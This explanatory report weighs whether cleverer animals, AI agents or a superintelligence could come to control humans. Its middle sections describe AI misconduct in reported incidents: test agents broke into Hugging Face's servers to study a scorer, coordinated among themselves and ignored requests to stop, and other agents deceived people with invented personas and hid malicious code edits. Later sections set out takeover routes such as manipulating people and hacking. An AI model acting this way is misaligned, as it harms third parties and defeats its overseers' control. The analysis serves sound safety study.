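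Access to knowledge might make more difference to animals without hands if they could also talk to people. The physicist Stephen Hawking could move very little for much of his life, yet he wrote books and gave lectures using a speech computer. A horse or a dolphin with suitable equipment could hire staff, give orders and make speeches. Nuwer rules out dolphins because they live in the sea. That would limit them if they had to fight physically, but it would matter less if they could persuade people on land to act for them. Octopuses would still have little time to learn, because they die within a few years.

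### Would cleverer animals be hostile?

The scientists expected war mainly because humans have so often killed strangers and wiped out other species, and Cuthill saw no reason to think that other animals would be more altruistic. But human history reflects our species' disposition as well as its intelligence. Bonobos and chimpanzees are about equally intelligent, yet only chimpanzees regularly kill outsiders. The thought experiment changes only intelligence, so a horse that could reason like a person might still run from danger, as horses do now.

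Conflicts of interest are a better reason to expect trouble. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food. Even a gentle pig would have good reason to resist if it understood what a slaughterhouse was. But it would also understand that attacking the farmer would bring other farmers with guns, so hiding or finding a human ally might serve it better.

The members of each species also might not all take the same side. Kacelnik himself told Nuwer that animals compete within their species to benefit their own family or group. Chimpanzee groups fight their neighbours and might want human help against them. Human conquerors have often relied on such divisions. In 1521 Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies.

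People might well start the fighting. Cuthill remarked that humans react aggressively to strangers and threats, and a government that learned that horses could plot together might attack before finding out what they wanted. The forecast of conflict may therefore be right even if intelligence didn't make animals more aggressive.

### Intelligent bacteria

Call and Dunbar both thought that microbes might beat everyone. Bacteria are everywhere, including inside us, and Call pointed out that people could not get rid of them all because we need some to survive. Nuwer admits that intelligent bacteria are even more far-fetched than intelligent lions, since bacteria have no nervous system. The genome of the gut bacterium *E. coli* contains about as much information as a one-megabyte computer file.

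Bacteria can't become as intelligent as humans, but even if they did, most of their advantage would come from their numbers and their exposure to people, which they already have. Researchers linked about 7.7 million deaths in 2019 to 33 kinds of bacteria, roughly ten times the number of people mosquitoes kill.

Intelligence could help bacteria coordinate better. Many already release chemical signals and switch on certain genes, sometimes including those for toxins, only when enough of their neighbours are signalling too. Intelligent bacteria might wait longer and choose a better moment. But bacteria in one person's gut cannot signal to those in someone else's, so even intelligent bacteria could not plan a worldwide attack. Many would also have a reason to keep us alive, because they live in us. Call and Dunbar may be right that bacteria would outlast humans, but bacteria could do that without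 becoming intelligent.

### Human genes in mice

Biologists have put human genes into animals, mostly to find out how the human brain evolved. *FOXP2* is one of the best known of these genes, because people with a damaged copy have severe difficulty speaking. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version by two amino acids. *Humanized Foxp2 accelerates learning by enhancing transitions from declarative to procedural performance* (Schreiweis, Bornschein and colleagues, 2014) reports on mice given both changes.

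The mice ran a T-shaped maze in which the texture of the floor told them which way to turn for food. According to the McGovern Institute's *McGovern neuroscientists identify key role of language gene* (2014), a mouse first remembers such a rule as a fact and later follows it out of habit. Mice with the human changes learned faster than ordinary mice. They had no advantage in tests that needed only one of these kinds of memory, so the changes seem to improve learning only by helping mice turn a fact into a habit.

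The gene may also be less special than it once seemed. *The Vertebrate Genomes Project Phase I* (2026), a comparison of the DNA of hundreds of species, reports one of the two changes in most ray-finned fishes, the group that includes cod and goldfish. That change alone therefore cannot produce speech.

Another gene, *NOVA1*, has a change that is unique to modern humans. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025) reports that mice given the human version made different calls, both as pups and as adults. Nothing suggests that the mice could tell each other more than before.

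### Larger brains and better memory in monkeys

The human cerebral cortex is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. A gene that only humans have, *ARHGAP11B*, may be part of the reason, because it causes the stem cells that build the cortex to multiply. Heide and Huttner (2021), in *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly*, report that when researchers added it to mouse embryos, about half of them developed folds in the cortex, which is normally smooth in mice.

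The same gene also enlarged and folded the cortex of marmosets, small South American monkeys. Progress Educational Trust's *Human gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* reports that five of seven fetuses had the gene active in the cortex. The researchers removed the fetuses on day 101 of a 150-day pregnancy, so nobody knows whether the monkeys would have been more intelligent. Wieland Huttner, who led the work, said in a release from his institute, MPI-CBG's *Human brain size gene triggers bigger brain in monkeys* (2020), that his team had no plans to study behaviour. He thought it ethically problematic to create a line of monkeys that would pass the gene on.

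The evidence on whether ARHGAP11B affects thinking comes from mice. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites a study in which mice with the gene kept a larger cortex into adulthood and did better on cognitive tests.

In *Transgenic rhesus monkeys carrying the human MCPH1 gene copies show human-like neoteny*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2019) produced 11 rhesus monkeys with extra copies of a human gene for brain development, though only five lived long enough for repeated brain scans. The monkeys' brains grew no larger than normal but matured more slowly, as human brains do. Grey matter in the cortex reached its peak volume an average of 164 days later than normal.

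In a memory test, each monkey saw a coloured shape on a screen and had to pick it out again after a delay of up to 32 seconds. Those with the human gene chose correctly more often and responded faster. Shi and colleagues call these results preliminary. The sample was tiny, and the two groups also differed in how they were born. The modified monkeys were all delivered by caesarean section about a week early, and several were twins.

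In an experiment with another human gene, *SRGAP2C*, the results depended on the animals' age. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, timed macaques as they picked food out of small holes. At three to four years old, the monkeys with the human gene were slower than ordinary ones. At seven to eight, they were faster and succeeded more often. They were also less likely to reach straight for food behind a transparent barrier, a mistake that takes some self-control to avoid.

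### Human cells in mice and rats

In 2013 another team, at the University of Rochester, transplanted living human cells called glial progenitors into the brains of newborn mice. These cells develop into glia, which support nerve cells and influence the signals between them. The mice learned faster than ordinary mice in several tests, including a maze. Transplants of mouse glia had no such effect, so the improvement came from something about the human cells. Steven Goldman, one of the team's leaders, stressed that the cells made the mouse's brain more efficient but did not give it any specifically human abilities.

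In 2022 a team at Stanford University transplanted human brain organoids, small clumps of nerve tissue grown from stem cells, into newborn rats. The tissue grew to fill about a third of one brain hemisphere, and its cells responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The team also trained rats to lick a spout for water when light activated the human cells. The rats with transplants did no better than other rats on memory tests.

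All these animals are far less intelligent than humans. At best, they learn mazes faster, remember coloured shapes better or use their fingers more nimbly, all of which ordinary animals can do to some extent. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, compared with roughly 6 billion in a rhesus monkey and 70 million in a mouse. Wu (2019), in *After many a summer dies the swan*, asks how many genes one would have to replace before a chimpanzee could ride the subway without causing a panic, and observes that counting the differences in DNA does not answer the question.

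These experiments also provide little evidence about danger. Shi and colleagues recorded behaviours including sleeping, feeding and self-injury, but not attacks on other monkeys.

### Power and the case for enhancing animals

Some people want to go much further. In *All Together Now* (2006), Dvorsky argues that humans may have a duty to enhance other animals and bring them into human society. He wants them to have "individual and group self-determination", which would let them refuse what people want from them. James Hughes, a fellow transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to go beyond biological limits), asks in VICE's *If we can make animals smarter, should we* whether we should help other species out of their "custodial relationship with humanity". Brin, quoted in First Things' *Now Transhumanists Want to Control Animal Evolution*, thinks a barrier keeps dolphins, apes, crows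 and parrots from becoming more intelligent.

Dvorsky suspects that people who urge caution care less about animal welfare than about keeping humans dominant. Velcro City's *Uplift ethics and transhuman hubris* counters that assuming animals would want to be like us, and deciding for them, is more self-centred. In his reply, quoted in Futurismic's *Uplift ethics, round two*, Dvorsky denies that he necessarily wants to make animals human, but predicts that the whole biosphere will eventually come under "intelligent oversight". This does little to answer the worry about power, since the overseers would control every other species.

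Brin is more alert to this problem in his fiction. His humans treat the chimpanzees and dolphins they have uplifted more or less as partners, but elsewhere in his galaxy an uplifted species owes its makers 100,000 years of service.

Safety can also conflict with freedom. The obvious way to make a cleverer animal safe would be to make it tamer too, as Belyaev did when he bred foxes for tameness. Dvorsky would forbid modifications that deliberately constrain an animal's psychology or physical abilities. His rule would protect animals from becoming contented slaves, but it would also leave people living beside intelligent animals whose temperament nobody had chosen. Keeping enhanced animals caged would be worse for them, because they would understand their situation, and it would give them a reason to attack.

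Regulators have concentrated on more immediate risks. In 2011 Britain's Academy of Medical Sciences recommended that, for now, nobody should put enough human nerve cells into a monkey or ape to risk giving it human-like behaviour. Gizmodo's *Should we create animals with human-like intelligence* presents the academy's report as a sign that dangers from science fiction had become a serious concern. The academy's limit applies to one kind of experiment in one country, and local law determines whether laboratories elsewhere observe it.

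## AI agents: software that acts through networks and people

An AI model has no body, and by itself it only turns text or images into more text. To make an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, developers connect a model to other software. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to open a file, and a program runs the command and returns the result. The model then writes the next command, and the cycle may repeat thousands of times. The harm an agent can do therefore depends on which commands the program will run and which computers and people the agent can reach.

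### Means without a body

| Means | Who usually grants it | What the agent can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Whoever runs the computer the agent works on | Reach other computers and send messages |
| Accounts and passwords | The user or the user's employer | Act with that person's authority |
| Money | Someone who connects a payment card or a cryptocurrency wallet | Buy services, computing power or labour |
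| Copies of itself | The developer, or a customer who pays for the computing | Work on many things at once |
| Machines | The owner who connects them to the software | Move or change physical things |
| People who act on its words | Each of those people | Anything those people can do |

An agent can also acquire resources that nobody decided to give it. It can find passwords that people have left on public web pages by mistake, or break into a computer and use whatever that computer can access.

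A program can use a cryptocurrency wallet with only a secret key, although it cannot open a bank account in its own name. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account, after exchanging posts with it.

An agent would have more difficulty copying itself without human help. A leading model is a very large file that its owner keeps secret, and running it takes expensive chips. To set up a copy elsewhere, an agent would have to steal the file and find somewhere to run it. But companies often start thousands of agents from the same model, so an agent may already have many copies working beside it. Bengio and colleagues count having many copies, and the speed at which they can exchange information, among the advantages AI could have over humans.

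Stix and colleagues advise anyone deploying an agent to ask whether the task needs each affordance, consider every action the affordance would make possible, and grant as few permissions as the task allows. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege. It is hard to follow because an ordinary tool may allow actions that nobody thought of.

### Attacks on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, measures how well AI models can hack. In its simpler tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of data by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. No model could solve the expert versions of these tests before April 2025. A year later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded on them 73% of the time.

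A real attack involves solving many such problems in a row. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to explore and take over, and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it. The testers gave each model access to the network and told it to attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. The table includes later results.

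| Simulated network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos (May) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
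| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the GPT-5.5 result, which shows that more than one company's models had the ability. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so its failure revealed little about its skill with industrial machinery. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the newer version was the first model to get through the simulation.

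A small gain in ability can make a large difference to a long attack. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that an agent gets only one try at each, and that it succeeds with probability p. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is

$$P = p^{32}$$

An agent that gets 90% of steps right would finish about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so these figures only illustrate how the damage could rise quickly while the means stay the same. The improvement from three successes to six could also be luck, since each result comes from only ten attempts.

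The Last Ones was an easy target in one respect, because nobody was defending it and models weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which had much stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) gives the number of runs.

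Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the typical cost of a successful run at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, so money would hardly have limited an attacker. But the test favoured the models because AISI had disabled their safeguards against hacking, the network had no security staff, and a configuration mistake gave the models easier access to protected systems than the designers intended. The network was also small and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

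Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports.

Tests on real software support the same conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, found that success on easy tasks rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. The tasks used current commercial products with no planted flaws. OpenAI itself rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", meaning that "with the right tools and access" it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

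### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gained access that the company had tried to deny them. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI had left off the safeguards it uses for customers to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked on computers without internet access, but they could install software from an internal library that was connected to the internet.

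OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used the library both to exchange messages and to reach the internet. Hugging Face hosts AI models and data, and on 10 July one agent shared 14 login credentials that the company's users had exposed publicly. Over the next three days, agents used credentials like these together with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face.

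They ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained more credentials and some internal data, according to OpenAI's technical report. They then took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers before the company traced the activity and began shutting it down on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. Stix and colleagues distinguish several degrees of loss of control. This incident probably belongs in the mildest, "deviation", which covers events that cause some harm but fall short of a national emergency.

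Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it could remove confidential information from the published account. The investigators say that, apart from the removals they mention, OpenAI took out nothing important to their conclusions.

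Together, the agents achieved something that probably none of them would have achieved alone. They divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Its influence depended on other agents accepting its instructions, much as Patel says a president's power depends on other people's cooperation. The agents also got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop.

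### Why the agents attacked

The agents attacked Hugging Face although it was not the target of the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to ExploitGym, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had got them in the approved way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

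Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents kept going where most people would give up or ask whether the problem contained a mistake. OpenAI found that earlier training had rewarded some kinds of cheating.

The records that OpenAI and the investigators published in August contradict another claim in Fortune's article, that the AI did not know it was hacking. One agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help with cheating and were inclined to help other agents. Neither motive involves wanting to hurt anyone, so an agent can be dangerous without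 that aim.

Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. When one agent suggested writing to a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would mean manipulating a real person. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then treated a "GO" message from another agent as permission. Agents built on the same model could therefore behave very differently, and a message from another agent could change what they did.

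OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority attacked. But of the 533 agents on the message board while the attack was under way, more than 90% soon joined the attack. Finding the board may have made an agent more likely to attack. Comparing the agents on the board with the rest exaggerates the board's influence, though, because agents that were already trying to cheat were also more likely to find it.

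People missed chances to stop the agents. A team inside OpenAI noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's report as an account of several warnings that OpenAI failed to act on. OpenAI estimates that monitoring software it already used elsewhere would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach.

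### The institute's tests on the open internet

In a separate incident that month, AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also disabled the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and some systems they had to avoid. But nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the rest of the internet.

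AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Agents also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so Mythos 5's nine runs are not independent evidence of its disposition.

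The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened a suspicious file, but did so on an isolated system. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but warned that it was narrowly avoided in several cases. Its staff noticed unusual data leaving a test computer on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. He is right that AISI supplied the means, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* stresses that no agent broke out of its isolated computer. But AISI had not told any agent to deceive people. In some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI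 could not establish whether or when the agents recognised that the people they were deceiving were real.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Later models are not clearly safer. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, reports a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra produced 34 serious warnings and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 73. But in a simulated version of the attack on software projects, AISI found in September that Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. These figures count only completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate could come from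 greater skill rather than a stronger tendency to attack.

### Attacks that people direct

When a person tells an agent what to attack, the person's intentions matter more than the agent's own tendencies, provided the agent obeys. On 26 November 2026 an attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The department took several online services down as a precaution, but payments continued. According to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham inferred the use of AI from the speed and nature of the activity. He did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

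The NCSC had already reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), the centre said the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no ability that ordinary criminals lacked, but they could attack faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In the formula from the first section, this mostly increases E, the number of encounters, rather than the damage each one does.

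### Persuading people to act

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and the University of Oxford report that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Hackenburg and others had earlier tested how well AI models could persuade about 77,000 people in Britain. The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, which suggests that AI's advantage may come partly from producing relevant arguments quickly rather than from any special insight into a person's weaknesses. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

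Changing someone's opinion or getting a donation is much easier than getting someone to commit a crime. The maintainer in AISI's test refused even to accept a piece of code. But an agent can write to far more people than a human swindler can. As an invented example, suppose each person has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing to help. The chance of finding at least one helper among n people is

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

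With 3,000 people, the chance is about 95%. The agent would also have given nearly 3,000 others a reason to report it. Like Aum Shinrikyo's scientists, it would risk exposure with each attempt.

### Helping beginners in the laboratory

Someone who agrees to help an AI may lack the skill to do so. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of biology tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

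These percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about nine percentage points to raising it by about six. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, but these differences could have been due to chance. So the trial rules out a very large benefit from the models its participants used, but not a modest one.

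Participants worked in the summer of 2025 with the models then available. The success rate of models on AISI's expert hacking tests rose from zero to 73% in roughly a year, so a result from mid-2025 may be a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 can do. Newer models might also be better at identifying a beginner's mistake from a photograph or a confused description. Nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

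Progress in hacking may not carry over to biology. An agent can try a command, read the error and try again within seconds, whereas a beginner in a lab has to handle the samples and may wait days to learn that something went wrong. If the main obstacle is tacit knowledge, a more intelligent adviser might help only a little. Repeating the trial with newer models and more participants would help test this.

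### Robots and other machines

Robots could let software act physically without relying on people. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories in 2024, but most repeat fixed movements in one place. Even so, stationary robots were involved in most of the 41 robot-related workplace deaths that researchers found in the United States between 1992 and 2017.

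Mobile robots are less common and more varied. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities. In Ukraine, both armies use enormous numbers of armed drones. Human pilots fly most of them, though some can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target. Companies shipped only about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, by one market estimate. Many of those could walk, dance or move boxes but still needed human help with unfamiliar household tasks.

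AI models can already help people take control of such machines. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, staff with no background in robotics programmed a robot dog about twice as fast with an AI model as without one. In early 2026, a man who wanted to steer his robot vacuum with a game controller used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated. A security flaw also gave him access to about 7,000 machines belonging to other people.

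Software can also do physical damage without a robot. Hackers who attacked software used by European supermarkets caused fridges at several British meat suppliers to warm up overnight, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). There is no sign that AI was involved, but an agent that broke into the same software could do the same damage. Agents depend on data centres that people repair and supply with electricity. Robots cannot yet do all of that work, so an agent that disabled the power supply could also shut itself down.

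### Ability, access and disposition

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same goal and network access as the Astra models but failed on Zero Energy, so it was limited there by its ability. The beginners in the laboratory also had instructions and equipment, but most lacked the skill to finish. Access is the more obvious limit for robots, because software cannot use robotic hands until someone builds and connects them.

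The July incidents show how one limit on an agent can depend on another. Isolation kept OpenAI's agents off the internet only until they could find flaws in the software library. AISI's agents already had internet access, but they needed a maintainer's approval and failed to get it. Isolation becomes a weaker barrier as agents get better at hacking, and requiring human approval may also become less effective as they get better at persuasion.

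The disposition of some agents limited the harm from the attack on Hugging Face, because they refused to join it. Disposition also seems to explain much of the difference between OpenAI's test agents and its public products. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to attack computer systems more than 100-fold. This is the company's own result, and the surrounding software may also have changed what the model could do. Disposition also offers little protection if someone steals a model and removes its safeguards.

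Bengio and colleagues suggest making agents safer by narrowing their knowledge, restricting their actions, limiting how far ahead they can plan, or having a separate AI check their proposed actions. The first three would also make agents less useful. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to lead companies and governments to give agents broader access in more important settings.

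## The argument from chimpanzees to superintelligence

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody can test how dangerous one would be. Many writers argue from an older case instead. People log the forests where chimpanzees live, set aside parks to protect them and decide how many to keep in zoos, and the chimpanzees have no say in any of it. The argument goes like this:

1. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent.
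2. AI could become more intelligent than humans by as much as humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, or by more.
3. So AI could control the fate of humans.

The conclusion is about control, which need not involve killing. Chimpanzees still exist, but their survival depends mostly on what people do.

François Chollet, who created the programming tool Keras, had argued that AI could not race far ahead of us. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary of the argument, which says that no intelligence is fully general, that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do, and that most human intelligence is outside our heads, in our civilisation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*,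 he countered several of Chollet's points with the chimpanzee comparison. It is a fair answer to the point about surroundings, since humans and chimpanzees both lived in Africa for a very long time and only humans built cities there. But the people who built the cities had a great deal of inherited knowledge to work with, as Chollet would expect.

Even Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight".

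### How far AI could exceed humans

Carlsmith supports the second premise with the physical limits of the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at a few hundred metres a second at most, about a million times slower than light. These figures come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They make it unlikely that human brains are as good as a thinking machine can get, but they don't show how to build a better one. Speed alone isn't enough, since even a pocket calculator is much faster than a neuron.

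In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a large gap might open if a machine good enough at designing machines designed a better one, which could then design a better one still. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system can improve itself by using the abilities it has already improved.

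Suppose the first round of improvement adds 10 points. If each later round adds 80% as much as the one before, the total levels off near 50 points. If each round adds 110% as much, the total passes 570 points after 20 rounds and keeps accelerating. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for AI. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that technology already helps people make better technology, and that this loop can run quickly or slowly.

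Because species are hard to rank by intelligence, "as much or more" is also only a rough comparison.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom tries to explain how intelligence would turn into control. He lists six skills, which he calls superpowers, that would help an AI take over the world. A reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 8*, describes how an AI might use them. The last column of the table, added for this report, lists what each skill would have to work with.

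| Superpower | What it could do for an AI | What the AI would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Make the AI itself more intelligent | Computing power and access to its own design |
| Strategising | Achieve distant goals and overcome opposition | Reliable information about the world |
| Social manipulation | Win support, influence what people do and escape their control | People to talk to |
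| Hacking | Steal money, hardware and infrastructure | A network connection |
| Technology research | Create weapons and other new means | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Economic productivity | Earn money to spend on influence and equipment | Customers and a way to collect payment |

An AI might not need all six abilities at the start. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* thought intelligence amplification was the most important, but suggested that an AI extremely skilled at social manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. The AI could also pay for that work with money from hacking or ordinary business.

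Even so, every row assumes some access to the world. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university seminar's reconstruction of the book, makes this assumption explicit with the premise that a superintelligence has the "cognitive and physical means" to control any resource on Earth. Granting the physical means already grants much of the conclusion. Bostrom's case is strongest where the AI can use its skills to get the means, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. It is weakest for technology research, because running experiments and building factories takes time however good the plan is.

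### One winner and many losers

In *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, gjm objects that the first premise rests on a single case. Chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards, which fairly often kill them, and they do not reshape the forest to suit themselves. More generally, gjm knows of no pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area controls it. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats.

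Humans dominate lions, mice and elephants as well as chimpanzees, but these examples amount to a single case because the dominant species is always the same. Humans differ from all these animals in language, weapons, hands and numbers as well as in intelligence, and we cannot tell from one case which of these differences mattered most.

According to gjm, humans may have crossed a threshold that no other animal has reached. People who replied suggested candidates for it, including better weapons than any animal's teeth, shelter and stored food, and knowledge that passes from one generation to the next. There might be another threshold above us for AI to cross. According to the post, this is an open question, and there is no good reason to be, say, 90% confident of it.

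This objection weakens some versions of the argument more than others. One case is enough to show that a species with better minds can end up controlling another, so it supports a conclusion about what could happen, but not about how likely it is.

A species can also control another without being safe from it. Mosquitoes kill hundreds of thousands of people a year, yet Sotos writes that biologists are close to being able to wipe out the *Anopheles* species that carry malaria. They would use a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. If it works, humans will have wiped out insects whose bites they failed to stop for thousands of years. Humans might likewise be able to hurt a superintelligence long after it had overtaken them.

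Another reply to gjm argues that the cleverer side need not win a conflict, and that many animals avoid fights altogether. In the Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, pairs of animals compete for something worth V. Two doves share it, and a dove that meets a hawk gives way. When two hawks meet they fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or of suffering an injury that costs C. If C is larger than V, the population settles at

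$$\text{share of hawks} = \frac{V}{C}$$

When V is 4 and C is 10, 40% of the animals are hawks, and both types do equally well. The calculation does not include intelligence. In the related game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly locks the steering wheel will beat a clever opponent, because the opponent's best choice is then to swerve.

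But the simplest version of the Hawk-Dove game assigns both sides the same value for winning (V) and the same harm from losing a fight (C). Chimpanzees who outnumber a victim eight to one risk much less in a fight than the victim does. If a superintelligence could make its own C smaller than V, perhaps by attacking from a distance, it would do better by fighting, whatever the other side did. So the game offers a reason to think peace is possible between unequal minds, but only while each can hurt the other.

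### Culture, copies and speed

A more serious objection is that humans owe their power to culture. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes the writer David Chapman, who says that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He argues that the technologies that changed this accumulated only in the last few thousand years, apparently without any rise in innate intelligence. This is somewhat exaggerated, because hunter-gatherers probably drove many large mammals to extinction.

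Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average ability in modern America. Alice may struggle all day for a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob benefits from the intelligence of all the people who lived between them, and from banks and messaging systems that let millions of people work together. Grace argues that an AI merely as intelligent as a human, without access to any of this, would be about as powerful as Alice.

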